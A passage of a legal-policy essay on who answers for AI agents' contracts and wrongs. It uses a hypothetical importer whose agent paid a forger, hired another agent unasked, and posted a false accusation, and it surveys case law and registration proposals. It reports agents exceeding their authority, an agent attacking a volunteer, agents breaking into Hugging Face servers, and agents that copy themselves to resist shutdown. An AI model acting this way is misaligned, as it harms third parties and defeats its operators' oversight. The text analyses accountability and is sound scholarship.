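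But this seller had forged the documents, and ordinary contract law generally lets a party cancel a contract that the other side obtained by fraud. The Model Law's optional Article 8 would also prevent the seller from relying on the agent's action if the importer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the importer did not expect it. The forger knew that the importer did not expect to pay for nothing. The first condition is harder to meet, because paying deposits was part of what the importer had rented the agent to do.

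Article 8 fits glitches better. Suppose a faulty update makes a small shop's agent order 10,000 crates of lamps instead of ten. A supplier that has sold the shop ten crates a month for years should realize something has gone wrong, and under Article 8 it could not insist on the sale.

Fraud and mistake also depend on what a party believed, but the importer was asleep and had no beliefs about the transaction. UNCITRAL's members considered a rule for this situation, and one suggestion was to infer a party's state of mind from how its system was programmed and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. They left the matter to judges. A judge would have little difficulty finding fraud in the forged documents, since otherwise the law could not recognise fraud against a business that buys through software. It would be harder to decide whether the importer "knew" about a warning in the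 seller's terms that only the agent had read.

### Getting the money back

The right to cancel is of little use if the forger has disappeared. The importer's bank would probably refuse a refund because the agent paid with credentials that the importer had given it. The importer could then try to recover the money only from the software company.

The Model Law does not affect a user's claims against the company that supplies the system, so the importer's claim against that company would depend largely on the rental contract. Software contracts often cap the company's liability or exclude liability for financial losses altogether. The importer's best hope would be a specific promise that the company had broken, for example that the agent would check a new supplier's bank details with an independent source before paying. A vague promise of "intelligent procurement" would be much less useful.

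Better contracts could prevent some of these disputes. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a joint project with UNCITRAL, starts from the premise that legislation will take time. Businesses could put its terms into a framework contract with a regular trading partner or into the rules of an online marketplace. This would help the importer with suppliers it already knows, but not much with a forger, who will agree to any terms without intending to keep them.

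### An AI agent is not an agent in law

The law has long had rules for people who make contracts on behalf of others, whom it also calls agents, but these rules fit AI agents badly. Under the standard American definition, which Kolt quotes, agency arises when one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other person consents. An AI agent is not a person in law and cannot consent. UNCITRAL avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" in the Model Law because they might imply that a system had a will of its own.

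Agency law relies on the agent having something to lose. A human agent who claims more authority than they have may have to compensate the person they dealt with. One who takes a bribe can lose their commission and face a claim from their employer. Neither penalty can deter software that owns nothing. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for unreliable agents, will work well on systems that act at unprecedented speed and make decisions people cannot interpret.

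Agency law could also give a different answer about the deposit. Suppose the importer had told its agent never to pay more than $5,000, and the agent paid an honest seller $40,000 anyway. The agent had no actual authority to do so, but the importer would still have to honor the deal if the agent had apparent authority, meaning that the importer's own words or conduct had led the seller to reasonably believe the agent could spend this much. The seller never spoke to anyone at the importer, so the outcome would probably depend on whether giving software access to a bank account counts as such conduct. Under the Model Law, that question doesn't arise, because the importer used the agent to buy goods and the purchase is attributed to it even if the price was a surprise. This rule is simpler and better for sellers, but a private spending limit does little to protect the importer unless the software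 enforces it.

Kolt nevertheless thinks agency law helps identify what can go wrong. *Governing AI Agents* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are off limits, when the agent should report back, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. A human agent generally needs permission to delegate a task that requires judgment. The importer's agent engaged a second agent without asking, and apparently nobody had told it whether it could.

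### The accusation: looking for a careless person

The rival's most direct claim would be for defamation. The Model Law's attribution rule would not apply because it covers only contracts. If the post appeared under the importer's name, the rival would naturally sue the importer, but in the United States even a private plaintiff must usually show that the publisher of a false statement was at least negligent.

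Negligence depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen and done. Blycha and colleagues point out that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable. This is convincing for the deposit but less so for the accusation, because a firm that rents software to order goods does not naturally think of libel.

The software company is in a weaker position than the importer here, because it connected a purchasing agent to a publishing tool. It would also struggle to argue that no one could have predicted the result after February 2026, when an agent published its attack on the volunteer Scott Shambaugh. Official advice is also becoming more specific. According to Baker McKenzie, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners have urged organizations to give agents only the access they need, log what they do, and keep them under human oversight. A court could use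 this guidance as evidence of what a careful company does, although it does not create a right to compensation.

The rival would then have to prove that the carelessness caused its loss. Some of its customers might have left anyway, and a human reviewer might have approved the post. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares this problem to medical malpractice, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. Courts have found ways to deal with that uncertainty, and Herbosch would apply the same methods to AI. He argues that many scholars exaggerate how disruptive AI is, and that tort law needs targeted changes for very complex or opaque systems, not complete replacement.

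Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to use an AI system, such as the driver of a self-driving car, from people who are unknowingly subjected to one, such as a hospital patient. The importer is like the driver and its rival is like the patient. This difference is a good reason to give the rival an easier claim, but ordinary negligence law requires both to prove carelessness.

The best-known early ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on the airline's website said that passengers could apply for a discounted bereavement fare after traveling. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay the difference. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded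 Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

Air Canada lost because the tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The ruling is often cited as proof that companies must answer for their AI systems, and this is probably right for a company's statements to its own customers. But the decision binds no other court, and the tribunal did not have to consider liability to a stranger like the importer's rival, or divide responsibility between the company that used the software and the one that built it.

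### Could the importer answer for its agent as for an employee?

If vicarious liability applied, the rival would not have to prove that the importer was careless. Under this doctrine, an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well. If a human buyer had posted the accusation from the company's account to win a better price from a supplier, the importer might well have had to pay.

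Vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for an employee's wrong, but it does not cover AI agents, because software cannot commit a wrong in law. If an agent is just a tool, an importer that uses it is responsible for a wrong only if it used the agent carelessly. That makes it hard to hold the importer responsible for an accusation by the agent that nobody expected, although it is easy to hold the importer to a contract the agent made.

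If the software company runs the agent as a service, it resembles an independent contractor, and customers do not generally have to pay for a contractor's wrongs. The importer could argue that it had bought a service and had no more control over the post than a shop has over its delivery firm's driving.

Courts could extend vicarious liability to AI agents by analogy, and the argument for doing so is strong. A business that replaces a human buyer with software gets the same work done at a lower cost. It would be odd if the business also escaped the liability it would have had for the human's actions. The difficulty is deciding which business replaced the human, since one software company may be doing the work of buyers at a thousand firms.

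### California removes one excuse

According to Baker McKenzie, California's Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the rival sued in California, neither the software company nor the importer could defend itself by arguing that nobody had approved the post.

The law only removes a defense, so the rival would still need to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants may also still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A software company that cannot argue that the agent acted by itself may be able to argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the post. The two arguments are nearly the same, and a judge will have to distinguish them.

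The law also applies to the model developer, the software company and the importer, without ranking them. It prevents them from blaming the machine, but each can still blame the other two. Baker McKenzie therefore advises companies to document who is responsible for what when they develop and deploy agents. That is sensible advice, though the rival would have to sue to obtain these documents.

### Is a bad agent a defective product?

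Product liability can make a manufacturer pay without proof that it was careless. American courts traditionally distinguish between manufacturing defects and design defects. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect because it differs from what the maker intended, and the maker is liable however carefully it ran the factory. If every bottle is too thin, the design is defective, and the victim must usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed. That can require nearly as much evidence as proving negligence.

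Herbosch concedes that AI does not fit this distinction neatly, but argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help victims, who could point to what was missing from the data without having to design a better model. The analogy is weaker because a cracked bottle is an exception, whereas every copy of a model shares the same training data. If the developer of the importer's model had trained it on too few forged invoices, all its customers would have the same problem, which looks more like a design defect, such as glass made too thin.

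The developer could also argue that it supplied a component. The maker of a sound component is not normally liable just because another company built a dangerous product with it. A general-purpose model that writes fluent English does not become defective when a software company lets it publish without a check.

A more basic obstacle is that product liability developed for injuries and damaged property, and courts are generally reluctant to apply it to purely financial losses. The importer lost money and its rival lost customers. Unless a court takes a new approach, product liability would probably help someone injured by a delivery drone more than it would help either of them.

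### Amazon v. Perplexity: does a shopping agent need permission?

The importer's agent may also have visited websites against their owners' wishes. The leading American case on this issue is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on where to click.

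Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. A browser describes itself to a website through a line of text called a "user-agent string". The dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a string that would have revealed that an AI agent was active and allowed Amazon to block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if it had the customer's.

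On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, which the judges took to mean a person. They described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person", and concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's own servers never communicated with Amazon's directly. Because the law is mainly criminal, the judges also resolved any doubt against liability. They noted that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

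The decision does not establish that shopping agents can hide their identity or ignore a site's refusal. The judges did not rule on permission because they had found that Perplexity was not the one accessing the site. They said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. They also limited the ruling to the evidence before them at an early stage of the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

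*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law. Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions Amazon's customers had accepted. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords.

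Relying on these conditions could shift responsibility to the user, who accepted them. If the importer had an account with an online wholesaler that banned agents, it might breach its contract every time its agent logged in. It would probably not know whether the agent identified itself, since the software company decides that. The importer could close this capability gap fairly easily by asking before it signed the rental contract.

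The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may also lead to a different result for the importer's agent. Comet runs on the user's computer, but the importer's agent runs on a hosting company's servers and presumably contacts websites from there. Cooley warns that agents that do not use the customer's computer as a relay carry a greater risk under the hacking laws. A court might therefore decide that the software company, rather than the importer, had accessed the wholesaler's site. The location of a browser may be a reasonable test for hacking, but it would be a poor way to decide who answers for a purchase, because the importer would have given the same instruction and wanted the same goods in either case.

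There is a good case for making agents identify themselves, because sellers could then apply extra checks and victims would know that a machine was involved. The case for requiring a website's permission is weaker, because it could reduce competition. Amazon, for example, has its own agentic products and could exclude every other company's agent. The Ninth Circuit thought that banning Perplexity's agent would "impair consumer choice". A legislature could require disclosure without giving websites an unlimited right to refuse agents.

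### The European Union: everyone is an operator

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act uses "operator" as a collective term for the provider, the deployer, the product manufacturer, the distributor, the importer and the authorized representative of a foreign provider. An importer here is a company that brings a foreign AI system onto the EU market. The software company and the firm that rented its agent would both be operators. The model developer would have separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

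Duties under the Act therefore depend on the specific role. Article 14 requires the provider of a system classified as high-risk to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to interpret and override its output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

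This division of labor is one of the Act's better features, because the importer could not build a stop control and the software company could not make sure that somebody at the importer was awake to use it. Like the MASS Code, the Act ties the human role to the means of performing it. Deployers must generally keep the system logs they control for at least six months, compared with 30 days for ships. But the Act does not give the overseer anything like a master's right to defy the company, or make the overseer personally liable to victims.

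These duties would probably not have applied to the purchasing agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, but not the ordinary buying of goods. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for the listed uses until as late as December 2027.

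The Act also relies on regulators and fines, not on claims by victims. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it, and only for losses resulting from death, injury, damaged property or destroyed data. The importer and its rival are businesses that lost money and custom, so they would have to rely on the applicable member state's contract and tort law.

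### Trading partners come before strangers

Present law is clearest for people who dealt with the agent. An honest seller could demand payment from the importer without knowing how the agent worked or which company built it. The second agent's owner could probably demand its fee the same way. It is also fairly clear that the importer bears the loss of the stolen deposit unless it catches the forger or has a favorable rental contract.

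The rival has no such certainty. It might sue the importer, the software company or both, and would have to prove carelessness using records the defendants hold. If the evidence showed that everyone had behaved reasonably, the rival would probably bear the loss itself.

The laws on tankers and aircraft give priority to strangers, meaning people who had no dealings with the operator. That order makes more sense for AI agents too, because a seller can ask for a guarantee or refuse to trade with a machine, while a rival harmed by the agent had no chance to refuse.

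## Proposals to require a named operator for every AI agent

Under present law, the importer's rival would have to find somebody to sue and then prove that somebody was careless. Several recent proposals would make finding a defendant easier by requiring a person or company to be named as responsible for an AI agent before it acts. The proposals borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and self-driving cars, but they disagree about who should be named.

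### Rajagopalan's three kinds of deployment

The most direct attempt to apply ship and aircraft rules to AI agents is a 2026 article by Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Her abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, argues against treating legal personhood for AI agents as the solution. The law has recognized nonhuman persons, such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, but they have always acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent can act without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for it.

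Rajagopalan divides deployments into three kinds:

- One firm builds and runs the agent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers are an example.
- Separate but known firms build and run it, as with the importer's purchasing agent.
- Nobody can identify a developer or deployer. The second agent, which the importer's agent engaged overnight, might be of this kind.

When one firm does everything, a plaintiff can easily tell whom to sue, even if the suit may fail. For example, Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face, claiming that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

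Rajagopalan tests all three kinds against five legal doctrines and finds that every doctrine fails for the third kind because there is no responsible party. Agency law requires a principal, products liability requires a manufacturer or seller, and negligence requires a person whose conduct a court can judge. Enterprise liability requires a business that can bear the costs of the activity it profits from. Even strict liability requires a defendant whom a court can order to pay, so it would not have helped Scott Shambaugh while the operator of the agent that attacked him was anonymous.

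The three kinds are harder to tell apart in practice. Known companies supplied the models behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh, and only its operator was hidden. The Hugging Face attack seemed to belong to the third kind until OpenAI came forward. Victims often cannot tell at first which kind of agent harmed them, which is a good reason to register all agents that can do serious harm, including those run by well-known firms.

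### Six layers of control

Rajagopalan's alternative to personhood has six layers, each loosely based on existing rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars or motor carriers (trucking and bus companies).

| Layer | Counterpart | Possible use in the importer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Ship registers | Link the purchasing agent to a company |
| Identification | Remote ID for drones | Make the second agent show a code before it is hired |
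| Verification | Checking that a ship's flag is genuine | Detect a false or stolen code |
| Financial responsibility | Tankers' insurance certificates | Give the rival a solvent party to claim from |
| Lifecycle traceability | The IMO number, which survives a change of owner | Show that the underlying model changed last week |
| Suspension | Withdrawal of a drone company's waiver | Stop the agent's payments and posts |

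Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, quote parts of the article that explain some of these layers. Registration shows who is responsible for an agent, and identification discloses this to the websites and trading partners the agent deals with. The responsible party should also show financial backing, in proportion to what the agent may do, before it can hold a wallet, carry out transactions or create "material financial exposure". A legislature would need to decide whether publishing creates such exposure. If it decides that publishing does not, the importer's rival would know who is responsible but might have no money to claim.

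Rajagopalan would treat an agent that cannot present a registration like a ship without a nationality. The agent would be presumed unlawful, and any service provider that follows the rules could refuse to deal with it.

A court can sell a ship to pay a claim, but an AI agent usually has nothing worth selling, so the money for claims has to come from the financial layer.

### Werbach's voluntary register

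Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register that would attract operators by offering them benefits. It would use a blockchain, a shared record that no single organization controls, and would have three tiers:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can recognize it.
- Standard registration creates a formal legal object with defined attributes and gives the registrant legal protections. Werbach's model is corporate law, in which limited liability is the incentive and courts can set it aside.
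- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the registrant does not, and a contract, readable by both people and software, for resolving disputes.

Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover AI agents. Insurance would make registration more attractive, and more registrations would give insurers better information, so the system could sustain itself without a government mandate.

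This could work well between businesses. A seller could refuse a $40,000 order from an agent without full registration. But the rival never agreed to deal with the importer's agent and had no chance to ask for a bond. If the rival's loss was larger than the bond, limited liability could leave it worse off than under present law. To protect strangers, at least the bond would have to be compulsory.

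### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require the providers of some AI agents to register. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* calls it the first proposed federal law to deal with the power of AI agents. The bill's main purpose is to promote competition. Large online platforms would have to let users delegate shopping, posting and account settings to an agent of their choice, but the agent's provider would have to register first.

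Warner's June draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines a provider as anyone who operates or offers such an agent, including a person who runs one only for themselves. The provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agent used the new access channels of any platform with more than 50 million American customers.

The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, and it or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Senator Warner's office (2026) describes the result as a registry for "trusted AI agents". The word "trusted" seems too generous if an agent can operate for months before anyone evaluates its provider.

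The draft requires an agent to protect its user's data, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, keep real-time records, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. No contract could waive these duties. The draft imposes them on the agent itself, which has no money to pay a fine. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations by them would count as the provider's own violation. Another clause allows the FTC to deregister a provider if one of its agents has violated the duties, so it is unclear whether a single disastrous payment by an agent would be enough to hold the provider responsible.

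The draft bill offers the importer's rival very little. It would require the agent to avoid foreseeable harm to its user, but not to anyone else. Under its procedure, users, platforms and agents could file complaints with the FTC, but the rival could not. A working group of federal agencies would study how to prevent harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not determine when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The bill also does not address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

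### Identifiers that do not reveal a name

A third approach relies on technical standards. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design for agent IDs that came out of a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and other organizations. An agent's owner would register it with an independent registry and receive an identifier. Like a license plate, the identifier would mean little to most people who saw it, but someone with a good reason could ask the registry to trace it.

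The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing the models it uses, the tests it has been through, the company that provides it, the person or company it acts for, and what it has permission to do. A trading partner could ignore all this, check only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular details. A bookshop might not check anything, while a supplier expecting $40,000 might want proof that the agent was allowed to spend that much. Hadfield and colleagues think the system could start without new legislation, using existing and proposed technical standards.

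Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies, and having software check the agent's authority each time it acts. This would address their complaint that technical credentials do not establish who is legally responsible. It would also require much more agreement between governments and companies about what the credentials mean.

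### Liability that depends on autonomy

Once a register has identified the parties, liability still has to be divided among them. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, suggests basing this on how much control the user has. It proposes five levels of autonomy, from agents that do narrow tasks under close supervision to agents that decide and act with minimal human intervention. Liability would stay mostly with the user at the lower levels and shift toward the developer at levels 4 and 5. The proposal is modelled on the UK's law on automated vehicles.

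Interface uses "developer" for everyone who builds part of the agent, and would often hold them jointly responsible so that victims don't have to identify which one made the mistake. The importer's agent, which paid and published with nobody watching, would be at level 4 or 5. The rival could therefore claim against the software company and the model developer together.

Interface concedes that this could make users careless. An importer might choose the most autonomous agent available because someone else would pay for its mistakes. Interface responds that neither side should be completely free of liability, which is sensible but makes the scale less decisive.

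A larger problem is that the software company could manipulate the level, for example by adding a button for approving payments. The agent might then drop to level 3 and liability would move to the importer, even if the importer's employees approved every payment without looking. Britain's self-driving test guards against this for cars, but Interface acknowledges that AI agents have no comparable authorization scheme and that measuring their autonomy is an unsolved research problem. The scale seems more useful for helping a judge decide how much care was reasonable than for deciding in advance who should be registered as the operator.

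### The importer's night under these rules

The five proposals differ on almost every practical point.

| Proposal | Who is named or liable | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajagopalan | A human, or an entity that humans own | Acting on outside systems, with financial backing required for riskier activity | Service providers, courts and regulators |
| Werbach | Whoever registers the agent | Nothing, since registration is voluntary | Trading partners, insurers and courts |
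| Warner | The provider | Access to a very large platform | The FTC and the platforms |
| Hadfield and colleagues | The person or company the agent acts for | A trading partner's request, with stricter checks for riskier acts | Trading partners and registries |
| Interface | The user at low autonomy, the developers at high autonomy | Harm | Courts and insurers |

For the same purchasing agent, Warner's draft would name the software company, Hadfield and colleagues would name the importer, and Interface would hold the software company and the model developer liable. A register could record all three, but one of them should have to answer first when an outsider complains. Otherwise the outsider would still have to work out which one to pursue.

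If a law made the software company the named operator and required banks and publishing platforms to check an agent's registration before serving it, the rival would benefit most. The accusation would carry an identifier, so the rival could ask the software company that night to take the post down. The rival would also know whom to sue, although it might still have to prove carelessness.

The rule would do less to prevent the deposit payment. A registered agent can still accept a forged document as real, and the forger could be a human with no agent to register. The payment would have gone through unless the law also required a spending limit or a check on new suppliers. The rule could have stopped the first agent from engaging the second if the second was unregistered and the software blocked unregistered agents.

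### An agent that engages other agents

Chains of agents are hard to trace because one missing record can break the connection. Suppose each agent correctly records which agent engaged it 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. An investigator could then trace a chain of three links about 86% of the time, and one of ten links about 60%.

Warner's draft bill would limit such chains. An agent could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and the second agent would have to be subject to the same duties. The importer had given no such authorization, so engaging the second agent would have been a violation if the bill covered this transaction. The limit would not apply when an agent starts other agents that the same company operates, which is reasonable because the company would still be responsible for them.

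A law also needs a fallback for when somebody ignores the limit. Cowen and Pearson suggest that anyone who transacts with an unregistered agent could become liable for what it does. Under such a rule, if the second agent had written the accusation, the rival could claim from the nearest registered operator without tracing the whole chain. That operator could then try to recover the money from whoever was further along.

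The fallback should cover only the job the agent was hired to do. A shop that sold paper to an unregistered agent should not have to pay for everything the agent later printed on it. But the software company chose to let its agent hire other agents and could have programmed it to refuse any without a valid identifier, so it is fair to hold the company responsible for the work it delegated.

### An agent copied thousands of times

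AI agents can copy, split, merge and swarm, as Arbel and colleagues put it, so a register with one entry for each agent would quickly become unmanageable. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as ones that last 20 years, and to track which agents came from which.

When one company runs all the copies of an agent, registering the company and having every copy carry the company's identifier is enough. About 700 agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Their number made the attack harder to investigate, but not harder to decide whose agents they were, since OpenAI was running all of them. Warner's draft also registers providers instead of individual agents, which is one of its more practical features.

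An identifier shared by all copies of an AI agent can be traced to the owner but does not show which copy was involved, just as one registration number for all of a hobbyist's drones does not show which drone was involved. Each copy therefore needs its own serial number in the operator's logs, even if the public register never lists it. Without one, the software company could not tell whether a single copy had a faulty instruction or all of them did.

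Liability is harder to assign when different people run copies of the same agent. Thousands of people have downloaded OpenClaw, the free program behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh, and many run it with nearly the same settings. Cowen and Pearson ask whether luck alone should decide which of them is liable. The law already accepts a lot of this kind of luck. Many drivers look at their phones, but only those who hit someone have to pay for an injury. Compulsory insurance makes this more tolerable because all drivers contribute to the cost. Requiring everyone who runs a powerful agent to pay a small premium could do the same.

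A suspension must also be able to reach every copy. If the registry marks the identifier as suspended, each bank or platform that checks it could refuse all the copies within minutes, much faster than a fleet of ships can be recalled. But the suspension would also stop the agents of customers who had no problem, so a registry should be able to suspend one function, such as publishing, and leave the rest running.

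### An owner who hides

The hardest case is an agent whose owner runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on servers rented under a false name. The model's developer may not know who is using it. Cowen and Pearson call an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or organization. They report that some platforms already let people create agents that have no activity logs or off switch and that copy themselves when someone tries to stop them.

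This owner will not register even if the law requires it, but still needs a server. The law could require hosting companies to verify the identity of customers who run agents, and to shut down an agent when a court or regulator reports it. A host can shut down an agent without knowing who owns it, so this may still work when registration has failed. The law could also make a host that skipped the identity check pay some of the victim's loss.

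The owner might respond by renting from a host in a country without such rules, or by paying somebody else to open the account. Cowen and Pearson expect these front men would often have little money, so a victim who found one would recover very little. Requiring a bond before the agent could make payments would help, because the money would be available no matter who had opened the account.

Rules for hosting companies cannot cover an agent that runs on its owner's computer. Blycha and colleagues also warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to data centers. Some victims would then have evidence of an attack but nobody to claim compensation from, as with the drones at Gatwick. To compensate them, a government would probably have to make registered operators pay into a common fund.

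### Refusing to deal with unregistered agents

Most of these proposals depend on other businesses turning unregistered agents away. Rajagopalan wants operating outside the rules to become harder "with every provider that complies". How much harder depends on the type of business. An agent needs only one willing host, so if 95% of hosts comply, the owner can rent from the other 5%. But an agent trying to defraud a particular company has to receive money from that company's bank, and one trying to damage a person's reputation has to publish where people will read it. Banks and popular platforms are therefore harder to replace than hosts, so their refusal should have more effect.

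Payment firms are the easiest place to start because they already have to identify their customers. Hadfield and colleagues suggest limiting the transactions agents may make and freezing accounts known to be linked to rogue agents. They also warn that strict limits could push agents toward cryptocurrency, where payments are hard to reverse and owners are hard to identify. AI companies could train their models to refuse cryptocurrency payments unless a human had authorized them, but someone with an open-weight model could undo that training.

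The record of financial enforcement gives little reason to expect complete success. Cowen and Pearson cite a 2011 United Nations report that found authorities seized less than 1% of laundered criminal proceeds. They concede that their system would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, replies that this is true of regulation in general. People evade the rules that require banks to identify their customers, but governments keep the rules because they improve behavior at the margin. This reply is convincing for careless operators, such as the person behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh, who might well have taken more care if setting it up had required a real name. It is less convincing for professional criminals, who already use false identities and could set up an agent under another one.

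Enforcement through intermediaries can also be abused. Broughel cites Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks from 2013 to drop lawful but unpopular customers such as payday lenders and gun dealers. The department ended the program in 2017. Broughel objects to the choice of targets rather than the method, and thinks such enforcement is legitimate if it is done openly, under a law, and against conduct that nobody defends. An operator that a bank or platform has refused should also get a reason and a chance to appeal. Warner's draft would give providers both when a platform turns away their agents on privacy or security grounds.

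Websites face the more basic problem of recognizing an unregistered agent. Perplexity's agent did not identify itself to Amazon, and other agents can imitate people. To exclude every unregistered agent, a website might have to make all its human visitors prove they are human. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* argues that systems for proving personhood would shape who can act, speak and transact online.

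This burden seems too great for reading or ordinary comments. A narrower rule could require a check when an account starts posting faster than any person could, or when its owner declares that an agent is using it. That rule would miss an agent that published a single false accusation from an ordinary-looking account, and the rival would still need the platform's records to find the owner.

### The cost to small users

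Warner's draft would treat a person who runs an agent for their own shopping as a provider, with the same duties of care and record-keeping as a large company. Someone who only wants help finding cheap flights might give up or use a big company's agent instead. Interface similarly notes a concern that stricter liability could deter smaller firms.

Exempting small operators would be a mistake, however, because one person with a home computer can run an agent that does serious damage. The agent that attacked Shambaugh was a hobby project. The exemption should depend on what the agent can do. An agent that only searches and compares prices could go unregistered. One that can spend up to $100 a month might need an identifier but no bond, and one that can pay a $40,000 deposit would need both. The importer could avoid most of the paperwork by renting an agent that its provider had already registered.

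The requirement would have to treat publishing as a serious power even for small users, since anyone can easily post a false accusation. A simple registration form built into programs like OpenClaw would keep the burden low, but somebody would have to check at least a sample of the names.

### Privacy and the need for a quick answer

A register of agents could reveal a great deal about their owners, especially if an agent shows the same identifier when it books medical appointments, contacts a lawyer and applies for jobs. Hadfield and colleagues would limit the data that registries collect. They suggest that a neutral third party could hold sensitive details and release them only through a legal process after an agent has caused harm.

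That protects privacy but may be too slow for the rival, who wants the accusation removed before its customers wake up. A registry could handle most emergencies without disclosing anything by forwarding the complaint to the operator and demanding a reply within, say, an hour. If no reply came, the registry could suspend the agent's ability to publish and let a court decide whether to disclose the owner's name. People would send false complaints to silence agents they disliked, so an automatic suspension should be short and the registry should be able to penalize repeated abuse.

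### A name without control

Registration could also produce a capability gap, for example if the register named the importer but only the software company could stop the agent. Companies might try to have each other named as the operator. A software company with strong bargaining power could require every customer who rents its agent to register as the operator.

Rajagopalan's six layers address part of this objection. Requiring financial backing makes it less useful to name an operator that exists only on paper, and suspension lets someone else stop the agent if its named operator cannot. But a regulator usually suspends an agent only after the first harm. To prevent that harm, the operator itself needs limits, alerts and a stop control.

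The law could therefore accept a company as the operator only if it held those controls, and forbid contracts that name the customer instead. The registry could test the controls by sending an unannounced stop request to each operator's emergency contact once or twice a year and recording how long the agent took to halt. If an operator needed nine hours, the registry could suspend its agents at night until it had someone on duty.

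## Proposals to make the agent's own legal entity answer

A named operator helps the importer's rival only if the rival can find that operator and collect money from it. In shipping, claimants have long been able to sue the ship itself when its owner hides or cannot pay. Some lawyers want an equivalent for AI agents, a registered legal entity with its own money that victims could claim against regardless of who controls it.

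### Suing the ship

Lawyers call a claim against a ship an action *in rem*, meaning against the thing rather than a person. The claimant asks a court for an arrest warrant, and once an officer serves it on the ship in port, the ship may not leave. An owner who wants it back usually gets an insurer to promise to pay whatever the court awards. If no owner appears, the court can sell the ship and divide the money among the claimants.

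Some claims also stay with a ship when its owner sells it. The victim of a collision, for example, has a maritime lien on the ship that remains valid even against a buyer who didn't know about the collision. The lien ranks ahead of a bank's mortgage on the ship.

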